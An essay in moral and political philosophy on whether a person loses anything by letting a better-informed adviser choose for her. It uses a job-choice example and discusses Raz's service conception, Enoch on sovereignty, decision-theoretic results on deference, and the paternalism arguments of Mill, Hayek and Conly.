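# Letting a better-informed decider choose for you, and the value of self-governance

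## What it means to let someone else choose for you

Moral and political philosophers have long asked whether people lose anything by letting a better judge choose for them. Legal philosophers face the question when they ask what could justify authority, medical ethicists when they write about informed consent, and political philosophers when they argue over how far a state may protect adults from their own choices. Most of these writers agree that someone else sometimes knows better, but they disagree about whether that is reason enough to let that person choose.

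Suppose Ana has two job offers and must pick one. In choices like this, she picks the job that is better for her seven times in ten. An adviser who knows her well, and who knows more than she does about employers and how people fare with them, picks the better job nine times in ten. What, if anything, does Ana lose by letting the adviser choose? The adviser might be a friend, a careers office or a piece of software. For now, it matters only that the adviser is a better-informed decider, meaning a person, institution or machine whose choices for Ana turn out better for her, on average, than her own.

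"Better for her" refers to Ana's well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as what is ultimately good for a person. Well-being differs from moral value. If Ana gives money to charity, the gift may be morally good and good for the people it reaches, but it may or may not be good for Ana. So the job in which she would do the most for the world may not be the better job for her. One of the entry's examples is close to her situation. A person considering a highly paid job many miles from friends and family has to weigh one part of well-being against another. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists in, but suppose for now that Ana and the adviser agree on what would make one job better for her, and that the adviser is better at recognizing it.

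### Advice, deferring, nudging and overruling

The adviser could be involved in several ways. In the most familiar case, the adviser tells Ana which job looks better and why, and Ana decides, perhaps giving that opinion a great deal of weight. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2023) considers this perfectly autonomous, since someone can ask experts about a retirement plan, decide partly on their advice, and still have made the decision themselves.

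Deferring goes further than taking advice. Ana takes the job the adviser picks because the adviser picked it, without settling for herself which job is better. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential theory of authority describes something similar. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that a legitimate command gives a person a reason to do as directed and also an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on considerations that point the other way. The command replaces those considerations, so the person does not weigh it against them. Ana's adviser has no right to command her, and she has no duty to obey, but her deferring works in the same way. If she weighed the adviser's pick against a shorter commute, even as a strong consideration, she would be back to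 taking advice.

People already try to defer to AI systems in this way. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency, includes cases in which a user asks the model to make an important life decision and says they will act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently handed the decision back, so the designers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. They still wanted the models to hand the decision back, because they assumed that people should not rely on current models for a decision like quitting a job after one brief exchange, and worried that a user who lets the model decide is less fully the source of their own action. A more capable model or a longer conversation might resolve the concern about reliance, but not the concern about who is the source of the action.

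A nudge leaves the choice with Ana but changes how her options are presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who brought the idea into public policy, define a nudge as a feature of how options are presented that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or much changing their economic incentives (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*). The standard example is an employer who enrols all staff in a pension plan and lets anyone opt out. Ana's adviser could fill in the acceptance form for the better job and leave it on her desk beside a blank form for the other job. She can still take either job, and the blank form would take only a minute to fill in, but she will probably sign the one that is ready.

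The adviser overrules Ana by taking the decision away from her, perhaps by turning down the worse job in her name or hiding the offer letter until the deadline has passed. Hiding a letter involves no force, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists lying and withholding information a person has a right to among the clear cases of interference, along with threats of physical compulsion.

### Consent and the power to take a decision back

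Ana may end up in the same job under all of these arrangements. The moral differences between them depend largely on whether she agreed and whether she can change her mind.

Consent changes what other people may do. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, borrows a line from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". An adviser who sends a letter accepting a job for Ana does her a favour if she asked for it, but comes close to forgery if she didn't know, even if the job is the right one. Enoch argues that people need this power to run their own lives, because if Ana's consent made no difference to what others might do with her body or her belongings, she would have little control over either. He also thinks consent deserves some suspicion. A man who hands his wallet to a robber under threat has not made it the robber's property.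 For Ana's agreement to count, nobody can have pressured her into it, and she should know roughly what she is handing over and to whom.

An arrangement to defer can last for years after a person consents to it. As long as Ana can dismiss the adviser, or refuse the job the adviser picks, the arrangement continues only because she lets it. Raz thought that following an authority leaves a person's self-reliance intact, because it is "one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority of another" (quoted in Kirby). Kirby argues that Raz can say this only if the person reliably believes that the authority is legitimate. Someone who follows a good authority out of fear, or by luck, does what she has reason to do without relying on her own judgement. If Kirby is right, Ana needs grounds for trusting the adviser, and she needs to notice if those grounds disappear.

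This is why signing her choices over permanently would be different. She would have agreed at the start, but the adviser's picks would bind her even if she later stopped trusting the adviser. John Stuart Mill argued that people should not be able to contract themselves into slavery, because restricting freedom now can protect it later. A permanent careers adviser is far from slavery, but it raises some of the same unease.

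Even free and continuing consent may not make someone autonomous. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, discusses the philosopher Thomas Hill's famous case of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and tends not to form interests of her own. Nobody forces her, and she is proud of the way she lives. Some philosophers count her as autonomous because she freely chooses to defer, while others still see a defect in her autonomy. Her agreement is a strong reason for outsiders to leave her alone, but it may not show that she is running her own life, and Ana's agreement may not show it either.

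### Paternalism and the value of choosing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is motivated only by the belief that it will make them better off or otherwise serve their interests or values. Ordinary advice isn't paternalistic because it doesn't interfere with Ana's choice, and deciding for her when she defers isn't either, because she has consented. An adviser who overrules her for her own good meets all three conditions. The hidden letter meets them too, even though Ana never objects, because she can't consent to something she doesn't know about. Nudging is harder to classify because the adviser hasn't removed any option, and philosophers still disagree about why the ready-made form seems to intrude on Ana's autonomy at all.

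Much of the philosophical writing relevant to Ana's case is about paternalism, so its arguments may not all apply to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes good that people receive with their consent from "good thrust upon them against their will". An objection to the second kind that rests only on the lack of consent does not apply to an adviser whom Ana has asked to choose for her. So if she loses anything by asking, it must be something a person can lose willingly.

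One candidate is the value of choosing itself. Philosophers distinguish intrinsic value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with the example of helping people in need. Helping them may be good because it is good that their needs are met, and that may be good because it pleases them. These explanations eventually end with something that is good for its own sake.

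The same questions apply to choosing one's own job. Someone might think choosing is instrumentally valuable because people who choose for themselves end up in work that suits them. Ana's record is evidence against this, since the adviser does better. Someone else might think it is instrumentally valuable because people who make their own decisions get better at making them. The adviser's record on these two jobs isn't evidence against that. If someone thinks Ana's choosing would be worth something even if it got her no better job and taught her nothing, they believe it has intrinsic value.

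The figures, including the adviser's nine in ten, should cover only the jobs themselves (the work, the pay, the colleagues, the distance from friends) and ignore who chose them. If choosing for oneself is part of what makes a life go well, a job Ana picked has an advantage over the same job picked by the adviser. Including that advantage in the figures would assume an answer to the question at issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about paternalism. If a person's good includes deciding for herself, facts about health and income alone cannot show that interference left her better off.

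### Sovereignty and non-alienation

Autonomy means running one's own life. Enoch argues that the word covers two values that usually go together, though a person can have one without the other. He imagines himself on a diet to which he is deeply committed, because he wants to stay healthy for the people he loves and the work he cares about. Someone offers him a fancy dessert and he gives in. Nobody forces him, and he is in control throughout, yet eating it clashes with what he cares about most. If his son, who knows his father's weakness, takes the dessert away, the father's life fits his own commitments better, but he loses his say over whether he eats the dessert.

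In Enoch's terms, the son promotes non-alienation, which is having a life that accords with one's own deep commitments, whoever brings that about. But he goes against sovereignty, which is having the final say over a matter in one's own life. Enoch holds that a paternalistic act is always, at least on its face, an attack on sovereignty, even when it brings someone's life closer to their commitments.

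Some people will doubt that the father has lost much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the modern debate to Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who thought that a decision deserves protection when it is rooted in the person's values. On that view, a weak-willed lapse deserves little protection. But the father can reasonably admit that he was deciding badly and still complain that the decision was his to make, which is hard to explain if autonomy involves only not being alienated from one's choices.

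If the adviser overruled Ana, she would be in the father's position. Her position when she defers is more puzzling, because she seems to have both values in full. Suppose she cares most about living near her parents but tends to forget this when offered a large salary. An adviser who remembers it may bring her life closer to her commitments than she would herself. She also keeps the final say, because she asked the adviser to choose and can still refuse the job. Enoch thinks that full autonomy also requires a particular connection between the two values.

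### Three views of autonomy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings of "autonomy" in the literature: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. Because the word has several meanings, people can agree on every fact about Ana and still disagree about whether she loses any autonomy by deferring. This section compares three views.

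People who understand autonomy as non-interference think a person has it so long as others leave her alone in matters that are her own business. Mill gave the classic account of which matters those are when he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Ana asked the adviser to choose, so nobody has interfered with her.

Those who understand autonomy as self-governance also expect a person to shape her life by her own judgement and values. Immanuel Kant expressed an early form of this ideal when he called on people to use their understanding "without direction from another" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who blindly follows an authority into a career falls short of the ideal, even if she follows gladly.

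Others treat autonomy as a right to make one's own decisions, even bad ones. For Kantians, denying an adult her own decisions, "however mistaken", treats her merely as a means to her own good. This right protects Ana against an adviser who overrules her, but it is less clear whether she gives anything up when she chooses not to use it.

### Why assume a good adviser

Suppose also that the adviser is honest, competent and cares about Ana, but still gets one choice in ten wrong. Real advisers take commissions, misread people and lose interest. Those are excellent reasons not to defer to them, but they wouldn't apply to a better adviser. Philosophers grant the assumption so that they can look for a loss to Ana that does not come from error or abuse, and that no improvement in the adviser would prevent.

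Enoch applies the same method to nudges. He finds that they still cause discomfort when he assumes that no one is abusing their power, when the nudger really does know better, and even when knowledge isn't the issue, as with a diner who fully accepts that the salad is better for him but wants the fries anyway. Intuitions like these are fairly weak evidence, because people have long experience of advisers who were not on their side, and they may not set that experience aside just because they are told to.

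Raz's theory offers firmer support, because Raz was defending authority. On Kirby's account of it, an authority is legitimate only if the person does better, by the reasons that already apply to her, when she follows it than when she does not. Ana's adviser seems to meet this condition. The authority must also base its directions on those same reasons, as an honest and caring adviser would. Raz's third requirement, the independence condition, is that acting on the best reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. He includes it because he thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives through the projects and relationships they choose, so a person sometimes has reason to decide for herself even though someone else would decide better. Choosing a job seems a plausible example, and a longer run of good picks by the adviser would not show otherwise.

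## The case that deferring costs nothing

The simplest case for deferring is that it leads to better results on average. Suppose we score how well each job would go for Ana, giving the right job 100 and the wrong one 0. If she decides for herself, she picks the right job seven times in ten, for an average score of 70. The adviser picks it nine times in ten, so deferring averages 90.

Ana might hope to do better still by combining her judgement with the adviser's. Suppose her mistakes have no connection with the adviser's. In 100 choices like this one, they would on average do as follows.

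| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana right | 63 | 7 |
| Ana wrong | 27 | 3 |

Ana and the adviser disagree in 34 of the 100 cases, and the adviser is right in 27 of those, or about 79%. Ana's opinion does carry some information, since the chance that the adviser's pick is right rises from 90% to about 95% when she agrees and falls to 79% when she disagrees. But 79% is much better than even, so she does best to take the adviser's pick either way. If she sided with herself in half of their disagreements, she would average 80 right choices out of 100 instead of 90.

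Real people's mistakes are rarely independent. Ana and the adviser have probably read the same job descriptions, and the same charming manager may have fooled them both. This doesn't matter much, because the adviser is right 20 more times in every 100. However their mistakes are related, the cases in which only the adviser is right must outnumber those in which only Ana is right by 20. With these two records, the adviser must be right in at least three quarters of their disagreements.

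Ana's opinion becomes useful if she has a third option. Suppose she could turn down both offers and keep looking, and that this is worth 85 to her. If she knew only the adviser's pick, she would accept it, because it is worth 90 on average. But when she and the adviser disagree, the pick is worth only 79, so she should keep looking. Doing this whenever they disagree raises her average to about 92. Her opinion also matters if she knows that she is unusually reliable on a particular question. She is right seven times in ten on average, but if she once worked for one of the employers, she may be right about that employer nineteen times in twenty. These are good reasons for Ana to tell the adviser what she thinks and knows before the adviser chooses, but weaker reasons for her to keep the decision, because an adviser who listens can use the same information.

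The calculation so far leaves out any value Ana gets from making the choice herself. If we include it, deciding for herself is worth 70 plus that value, and she should keep the decision only if the added value is more than 20, a fifth of the difference between the two jobs. A fifth is a lot to give up if the wrong job would make her miserable for years, but very little if the jobs are nearly alike. So unless choosing is worth more when the stakes are higher, Ana should keep her small decisions and hand over her big ones, which is probably not what most people would want.

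### Trusting an expert with any decision

Ana's example involves one decision with two options. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask more generally when you should be willing to let an expert decide for you, whatever the decision. Their "experts" include better-informed people, the objective chances and a person's own evidence. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to use the expert's opinions rather than your own for every decision, as if you were granting a power of attorney.

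They then work out how your opinions must be related to the expert's for this preference to make sense. The answer uses the idea of an estimate, which is the average of the values a quantity might have, weighted by how likely each value is. Ana "totally trusts" the adviser if

E_Ana(X | E_adviser(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

Here X can be anything Ana is unsure about, such as her salary in five years or how well she will get on with her colleagues. The condition is that if Ana learned only that the adviser's estimate of X was at least t, her own estimate would then be at least t, and if she learned only that the adviser's estimate was at most t, hers would then be at most t. She doesn't have to adopt the adviser's exact figure.

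The main result is that Ana totally trusts the adviser if and only if, in every possible decision problem, she expects the adviser's choice to turn out at least as well for her as any option she could pick on her own.

An example illustrates half of the proof. Suppose that the adviser's estimate of the yearly bonus at some firm is always either $10,000 or $5,000, and that Ana thinks the bonus averages only $8,000 when the estimate is $10,000, so total trust fails. The choice is between the bonus and a guaranteed $9,000. The adviser will take the bonus whenever the estimate is $10,000, and Ana expects to lose $1,000 each time that happens. When the estimate is $5,000, the adviser will take the guaranteed money, as Ana would have done anyway. So she would rather make this decision herself. Whenever total trust fails, someone could construct a choice like this one. For the other half of the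 proof, Dorst and colleagues start from a decision that Ana would rather make herself and show that she must not totally trust the adviser on some quantity. They find that quantity by looking at how much better Ana's preferred option is than whatever the adviser would pick.

Total trust requires more than a good record. Suppose Ana's adviser is 99% confident in every pick but right only 90% of the time. If she is choosing between two jobs, one worth 100 and the other 0, the overconfidence does no harm, because the adviser still picks the right job nine times in ten. But suppose she is deciding whether to put her savings into a friend's company, where she would gain 10 if it did well and lose 200 if it failed. An adviser who is 99% sure of success would invest, expecting a gain of about 8. Ana, who knows the adviser is right only 90% of the time, would expect a loss of 11. The adviser's record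 is a good reason to defer on the jobs, but not on every choice.

Dorst and colleagues find a similar result for accuracy. Totally trusting an expert is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting the expert to do better on just one measure, such as the Brier score (the squared error of a probability forecast), isn't enough.

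### Deferring compared with taking advice

An older result gives people a reason to gather information before they decide. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, provided that the person will respond to it rationally. In symbols,

max E(O) ≤ E[max E(O | evidence)].

The left side is the expected payoff of the best option O if she chooses now. The right side is her expected payoff if she looks at the evidence first, then picks whatever seems best. The right side is at least as large because she can still choose the option she would have chosen without looking, and she will switch only if the evidence makes another option look better.

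Information from a source can be very valuable even when letting that source decide would be a disaster. Good's theorem and the theorem about total trust are easy to confuse because both seem to recommend listening to people who know more, but an example from Dorst and colleagues shows the difference. Ana thinks two possibilities are equally likely, and an "anti-expert" always gives a probability of 80% to whichever one is false. Ana can bet on either possibility, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. She breaks even on average if she bets on her own, and she loses every time if she lets the anti-expert bet for her. But if she hears the anti-expert's opinion and bets the other way, she wins every time.

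The difference also matters when the adviser is good. The theorem about total trust compares deferring with deciding without hearing the adviser. If Ana can hear the adviser first, Good's theorem implies that deciding for herself is at least as good as deferring, because she can always do what the adviser recommends, and sometimes it is better.

Another of their examples, with stakes added, shows how. Suppose the adviser is judging whether a start-up that has offered Ana a job will survive. There are four equally likely situations. In one the adviser is correctly certain that the firm will survive, and in another correctly certain that it will fail. In the other two the adviser is 60% confident that it will survive, but it survives in only one of them. If Ana joins, she gains 45 if the firm survives and loses 55 if it fails. If she decides alone, she thinks survival is as likely as not, so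 she stays out and gets 0. If the adviser decides for her, she joins in three of the four situations and averages about 9. But if she hears how confident the adviser is, and knows that "60%" from this adviser means an even chance, she joins only when the adviser is certain the firm will survive, and averages about 11.

So the mathematics doesn't favour deferring over taking advice. But to get the extra 2 points, Ana has to know exactly how the adviser's confidence goes wrong. If she corrects the adviser in the wrong places, she does worse than by deferring, as when she sided with herself in half of their disagreements and her average fell to 80. Advice also takes time to understand and weigh. Someone who used advice perfectly would have no need to defer, so the case for deferring depends partly on how well people use advice.

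The proof that total trust is equivalent to being willing to hand over decisions covers only experts whom a person trusts on every question, and hardly anyone has an adviser like that. Ana may trust hers about jobs but not about whom to marry. For trust on a single question, Dorst and colleagues say it is easy to prove that anyone willing to hand over every decision that depends on the question must totally trust the expert about it. In 2021 they could only conjecture the converse. The missing proof doesn't affect Ana's choice between the two jobs, because her figures directly compare deferring with deciding for herself.

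### What these calculations assume

In this framework, Ana supplies the values, and the expert supplies the probabilities and picks the option with the highest expected payoff for her. If Ana cares more about living near her parents than about a large salary, an expert who ranks these the other way could choose badly for her even with all the facts right. The claim that she loses nothing by deferring therefore depends on both of them using the same measure of success, and one can doubt whether any two people share one completely.

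The theorem also assumes that the payoffs don't depend on who chooses. If choosing has value of its own, the theorem no longer guarantees that Ana should hand the decision over. The theorem isn't evidence that choosing has no such value, because that is one of its assumptions.

The argument also makes a less obvious assumption, that the person deferring is right to expect a gain. Total trust is a relation between Ana's opinions and the adviser's, so a person can totally trust a charlatan and wrongly expect to gain by deferring. Ana's figures avoid this problem only because they measure how often she and the adviser are actually right.

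### Raz's service conception of authority

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is closer to ordinary moral thinking than a theorem about estimates is, and it has a place for the value that the calculations leave out. Raz called it the service conception because it holds that an authority's job is to help the people who follow it act on reasons they already have. His normal justification thesis says that an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following it than by deciding for themselves.

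If all that matters is ending up in the right job, Ana's adviser meets this test, with 90 against 70. But the reasons Raz has in mind go beyond the payoffs in the calculation. They include Ana's duties to other people as well as her own good, so an adviser who found her the most pleasant job but ignored a promise she had made to her sister might fail the test. The thesis also requires that she would actually do better, not just that she expects to.

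The test can give different results for different people and subjects. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz pointed out that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even though most people are. Similarly, Ana's adviser could have a good claim to guide her but none to guide someone who had spent twenty years in recruitment.

Ana's numbers also help explain one of the stranger features of Raz's theory, that an authority's direction replaces a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. If Ana treats the adviser's pick as one strong consideration among others, her own view of the salary or the commute will sometimes outweigh it. Judging by her record, overruling the adviser will leave her worse off more often than better off. Raz used this kind of argument to defend the idea that an authority's direction should replace a person's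 own reasons.

The obvious worry is that this would have Ana take the adviser's recommendation of a firm even though she has just read that it is bankrupt. Raz answered by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, they have clearly made a mistake, though it may be tiny. An error of several thousand might be found only by redoing the whole sum. A person can notice a clear mistake without redoing the authority's reasoning, so Ana could refuse to follow clear mistakes and still defer on everything else. Raz left open whether an authority's directions stop binding when they are clearly mistaken, but Ana has no duty to obey, so refusing seems plainly sensible for her.

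On its own, the normal justification thesis would make deferring look right whenever someone else would decide better. The independence condition excludes cases where deciding for oneself matters more than getting the better result. Ana's case therefore depends on whether deciding for herself is worth more than 20 to her. Raz gave no way to calculate this, and the condition is easier to apply at the extremes. Almost no one thinks a patient should work out the dose of an anaesthetic just to decide it personally, while many people would want to choose their own spouse even if a matchmaker had a better record. Choosing a job seems to fall somewhere in between.

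The independence condition also leaves open why deciding for oneself might matter. Perhaps Ana would work harder at a job she had picked. She should add that advantage to her 70, but it is an effect of choosing, and there may be other ways to get it. An adviser who explained the pick well might leave her just as committed. If every reason for deciding for oneself were like this, a good enough adviser could in principle make up for all of them, and she would lose nothing by deferring. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to show that deciding for oneself has value apart from its effects.

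### Does managing one's own life have value of its own?

According to Enoch, the philosopher Mikhail Valdman draws something close to the distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation in *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), and then argues that sovereignty, or having the final say, has no value. If that is right, the 20 points that Ana would need can't come merely from the decision being hers.

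The denial is less extreme than it may sound, and one can argue for it from the decisions people already outsource. Many people let an accountant do their taxes and a fund manager invest their savings. They may worry about whether the accountant is any good, but few think their lives are slightly worse because someone else decided which expenses to deduct. If managing one's own affairs were good for its own sake, handing over even these decisions should involve at least a small loss.

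A natural reply is that choosing a job partly settles what sort of life a person has, while taxes and investments are only means to other things. A defender of the denial can accept that this difference matters and still ask what Ana loses. If the adviser chooses in light of her deepest commitments, her life reflects what she cares about better than if she had chosen for herself. She still does the work and makes the friends. She gives up comparing the offers and making up her mind, and it isn't obvious why those should be good in themselves when someone else could do them better.

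Handing over such a decision may still feel like a loss. The defender can attribute this feeling to people's experience of bad advisers and to a reasonable fear that people who never decide anything will get worse at deciding.

Knutzen, who is no critic of autonomy, gives the denial some support. The dissertation describes self-governance, in one sense of the word, as active self-management, such as keeping a schedule, committing oneself in advance, and working on one's own emotions. Knutzen concludes that its value is largely instrumental. People need it because they are forgetful and easily distracted, and it can also serve bad ends, as it does for a disciplined thief. Knutzen describes Randy, a talented man who freely and responsibly chooses to spend endless hours on video games that do nothing for his welfare. It is hard to see how making this choice himself makes Randy's life go better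 for him. Knutzen thinks parents should still want their child to have the capacity for free and responsible choice because it makes so many other good things possible, but this is a reason to value what the capacity leads to.

On other points, Knutzen gives Valdman's conclusion much less support. Knutzen follows Aristotle and Mill in thinking that being active is a large part of what is good for people, and that a world that funnelled everyone into good lives would lose something enormous. For example, someone forced to climb a mountain may show great skill, but reaching the top is less of an achievement than if they had chosen to climb it.

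It isn't clear that this counts against Ana's deferring. She agreed to it, so no one has forced her up the mountain, and a climber who lets a guide pick the mountain can still be proud of the climb. The objection has more force when making the decisions is part of the activity. A chess player who lets a computer choose every move will make much better moves, but in an obvious sense she has stopped playing. A climber who needed instructions for every handhold would be in a similar position. In cases like these, someone else's better choices can't give the person the good she was after.

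A defender of Valdman's conclusion can accept this too. The value in these cases belongs to playing chess or climbing, and an adviser who understood Ana's good would leave the moves to her. But raising a child and keeping up a friendship also seem to consist partly in making decisions about them, as does much skilled work. If most of a good life is like this, the claim that managing one's own life has no value of its own could be true and still justify handing over much less than it first seemed to.

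Enoch responds to Valdman briefly in a footnote, challenging anyone who agrees with Valdman to watch a clip from the television comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and insist that the hostess's autonomy "is in no sense compromised". The challenge relies on the viewer's intuition, and agreeing with Enoch about the hostess would not settle Ana's case, because Ana keeps the final say when she defers.

### The deferential wife

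Thomas Hill's deferential wife gladly serves her husband and tends not to form values of her own. She is a harder case for anyone who thinks people lose nothing by deferring willingly. As Knutzen points out, the case rules out some easy explanations of what is wrong. The wife doesn't defer to her husband on some matters in exchange for his deferring to her on others, and the law doesn't place her under his control, as it might have in Victorian England. If something is wrong with her situation, it has to lie in the deference itself or in the attitudes behind it.

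Gerald Dworkin's theory allows the wife to be autonomous. According to Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Dworkin understands autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and preferences and either accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order values. Dworkin also requires "procedural independence", meaning that a person's choices must not result from influences such as coercion and manipulation. The theory doesn't limit what an autonomous person can choose. If the wife can ask herself whether she wants to live this way, and no one has manipulated her into wanting it, she can be autonomous while deferring about almost everything. This view has the advantage of explaining why her case differs from that of a slave or a victim of brainwashing, who need other people to step in and protect them.

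Andrea Westlund and Paul Benson both think something is wrong with the wife's autonomy, but they explain the problem differently. Westlund holds that an autonomous person must be prepared to answer for herself when others ask for her reasons. A wife who can explain and defend her way of life might pass this test, but one who answers every question with her husband's opinion would not. Benson argues that an autonomous person needs certain attitudes toward herself, such as self-respect or a sense of her own worth. On this view, the wife's autonomy is defective if she defers because she thinks her interests matter less than her husband's.

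Neither view implies that Ana does anything wrong by deferring. She can explain that she defers because the adviser is right more often than she is. She takes her life seriously enough to want the better job, and admitting that someone else is a better judge of employers is no more servile than admitting that a doctor is a better judge of X-rays. Knutzen compares independence of mind to courage, which is valuable because people give in to fear too easily, but can also be misplaced. If Ana overruled the adviser merely to avoid being a follower, her independence would be misplaced.

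The husband also differs from Ana's adviser in that he chooses the clothes and guests he prefers, and nothing in the case suggests that his choices are better for his wife. Even if he always tried to choose what would suit her best, he would have little to base those choices on, since she tends not to form interests and values of her own. He could look after her health and comfort, but he couldn't make her life fit her deep commitments if she had hardly any. Ana's adviser likewise needs to know what each job would be worth to Ana to do the calculations for her. So someone who agrees with Valdman can still hold that the wife has lost, or never developed, something important, namely the commitments that would let anyone manage her life well on her behalf.

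A better test would be a woman who has firm commitments and strong self-respect and can explain why she defers. For forty years, she lets a better-informed decider make every decision for her. She can end the arrangement at any time but never wants to. She seems to meet Dworkin's, Westlund's and Benson's conditions, and her life fits her commitments better than it would if she ran it herself. If her life lacks something, it seems to be the value of self-governance that Valdman denies.

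Many people will feel that her life does lack something, but it is hard to tell what they are reacting to. People often find out what they care about by making decisions, and it is difficult to believe that her commitments would stay firm, or stay hers, through forty years of making none. If that is the source of the feeling, her deferring is bad because of what it does to her commitments, and the example doesn't show that managing her own life would have been good in itself. The worry is also much weaker for Ana, who is handing over one decision and keeping the rest.

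Even if Valdman is right, it doesn't follow that the adviser may overrule Ana when she wants to choose for herself. Enoch distinguishes autonomy as part of a good life from autonomy as a source of limits on what other people may do. Ana might gain nothing from having the final say over her job and still have a complaint against an adviser who took that say from her, just as stealing a coat wrongs its owner even if she was never going to wear it. But if having the final say does nothing for Ana, it is harder to explain why other people should respect it when overruling her would clearly make her better off.

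## The case for steering or overriding people for their own good

The idea that someone wiser should take charge of people who run their own lives badly is at least as old as Plato. His *Republic* pictures each person as a many-headed beast, a lion and a human being joined together, which stand for appetite, spirit and reason. Plato thought a life goes well when reason is in charge, but that in some people reason is naturally too weak to control the rest. His Socrates concludes that such a person ought to be the "slave" of someone in whom reason does rule. He says this is for the slave's own good, because everyone is better off under the rule of reason, "preferably indwelling and his own, but in default of that imposed from without".

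Unlike the case for deferring, this argument doesn't depend on anyone's consent. Plato would prefer people to rule themselves, but he doesn't say in this passage whether he values self-rule for its own sake or only as the most convenient way to be ruled by reason.

Two features of Plato's version make it hard to accept today. He divides people into those who can rule themselves and those who can't, and his example of the second group is manual workers. He also judges a life by how far reason rules in it, regardless of what the person wants. Modern defenders of paternalism mostly avoid both by arguing that nearly everyone makes the same kinds of mistakes, and that intervening can help people get what they themselves want.

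### Mill's and Hayek's arguments from knowledge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued against paternalism partly on the grounds that people care more about their own well-being than almost anyone else does, and that even the most ordinary person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and circumstances. An outsider has to rely on generalizations, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit the case. Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in private life was that it would probably happen "wrongly, and in the wrong place". When a majority makes laws about how other people should live, it is at best guessing what would be good for them, and often just enforcing its own tastes. One of his examples was the Puritans, who tried to suppress music, dancing and the theatre wherever they were powerful enough.

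Mill also considered the objection that some adults are no better at running their lives than children are, and that experience has shown that gambling and drunkenness are bad for people. He replied that society has the whole of a person's childhood in which to teach good sense and has itself to blame if it fails. He added that people with any independence of character rebel against coercion, sometimes by making a show of doing the opposite. This reply seems weaker than his argument from knowledge, because a gambler is no better off if society is to blame for his gambling.

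In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument against central economic planning. He accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date. Planners can't collect it as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in ways that matter for a particular decision. So Hayek thought the "man on the spot" should make the decision, using prices to learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy.

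Hayek was writing about planning an economy, but his point also applies to personal choices. Ana knows that she gets headaches under fluorescent lights and that her sister may soon need help with a baby. A careers office that knew only her age, degree and salary would not know either of these things.

Both arguments depend on how much a person knows compared with someone else, so they get weaker as the other party learns more. Mill had the general public in mind, and Hayek had a planning board with tables of figures, but Ana can tell her adviser about the headaches and the baby. Hayek allowed for this when he wrote that people's local knowledge could be used only if the decisions that depended on it were left to them or made with their "active coöperation". Ana is cooperating if she asks the adviser to choose and answers the adviser's questions. The knowledge she can't put into words, or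 doesn't think to mention, still favours letting her decide, but the adviser's better record already reflects whatever the adviser doesn't know.

In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gerald Dworkin points out that Mill said people care most about their own well-being and know most about their own feelings and circumstances, but never that they are the best judges of their own interests. Someone can know exactly how much they want a comfortable retirement and still be bad at saving for one.

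### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that people are often bad at choosing the means to their own goals, and that the law should sometimes stop them. Conly would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more, and limit how much they can borrow.

The argument starts with a stranger who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. Almost anyone would warn him, and if he didn't believe the warning, they would grab his arm. Conly thinks that in many ordinary situations, people are likewise about to do something gravely bad for themselves only because of an error in thinking. Psychologists and behavioural economists have found that such errors are common and predictable. These errors also defeat people's own purposes, since someone who smokes or never saves usually wants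 to be healthy and solvent in later life.

Telling people the facts would be the best remedy if it worked. It would probably work for the antifreeze, but smokers already "sort of know", as Conly puts it, that smoking is dangerous, without vividly grasping what that means for them. Higher prices and insurance premiums help, but not enough. Conly objects that nudges are manipulative, so they don't respect people's capacity to reason, and that they also leave the bad option open, so many people still take it. If none of these methods prevents a serious mistake, the remaining option is to make the mistake impossible.

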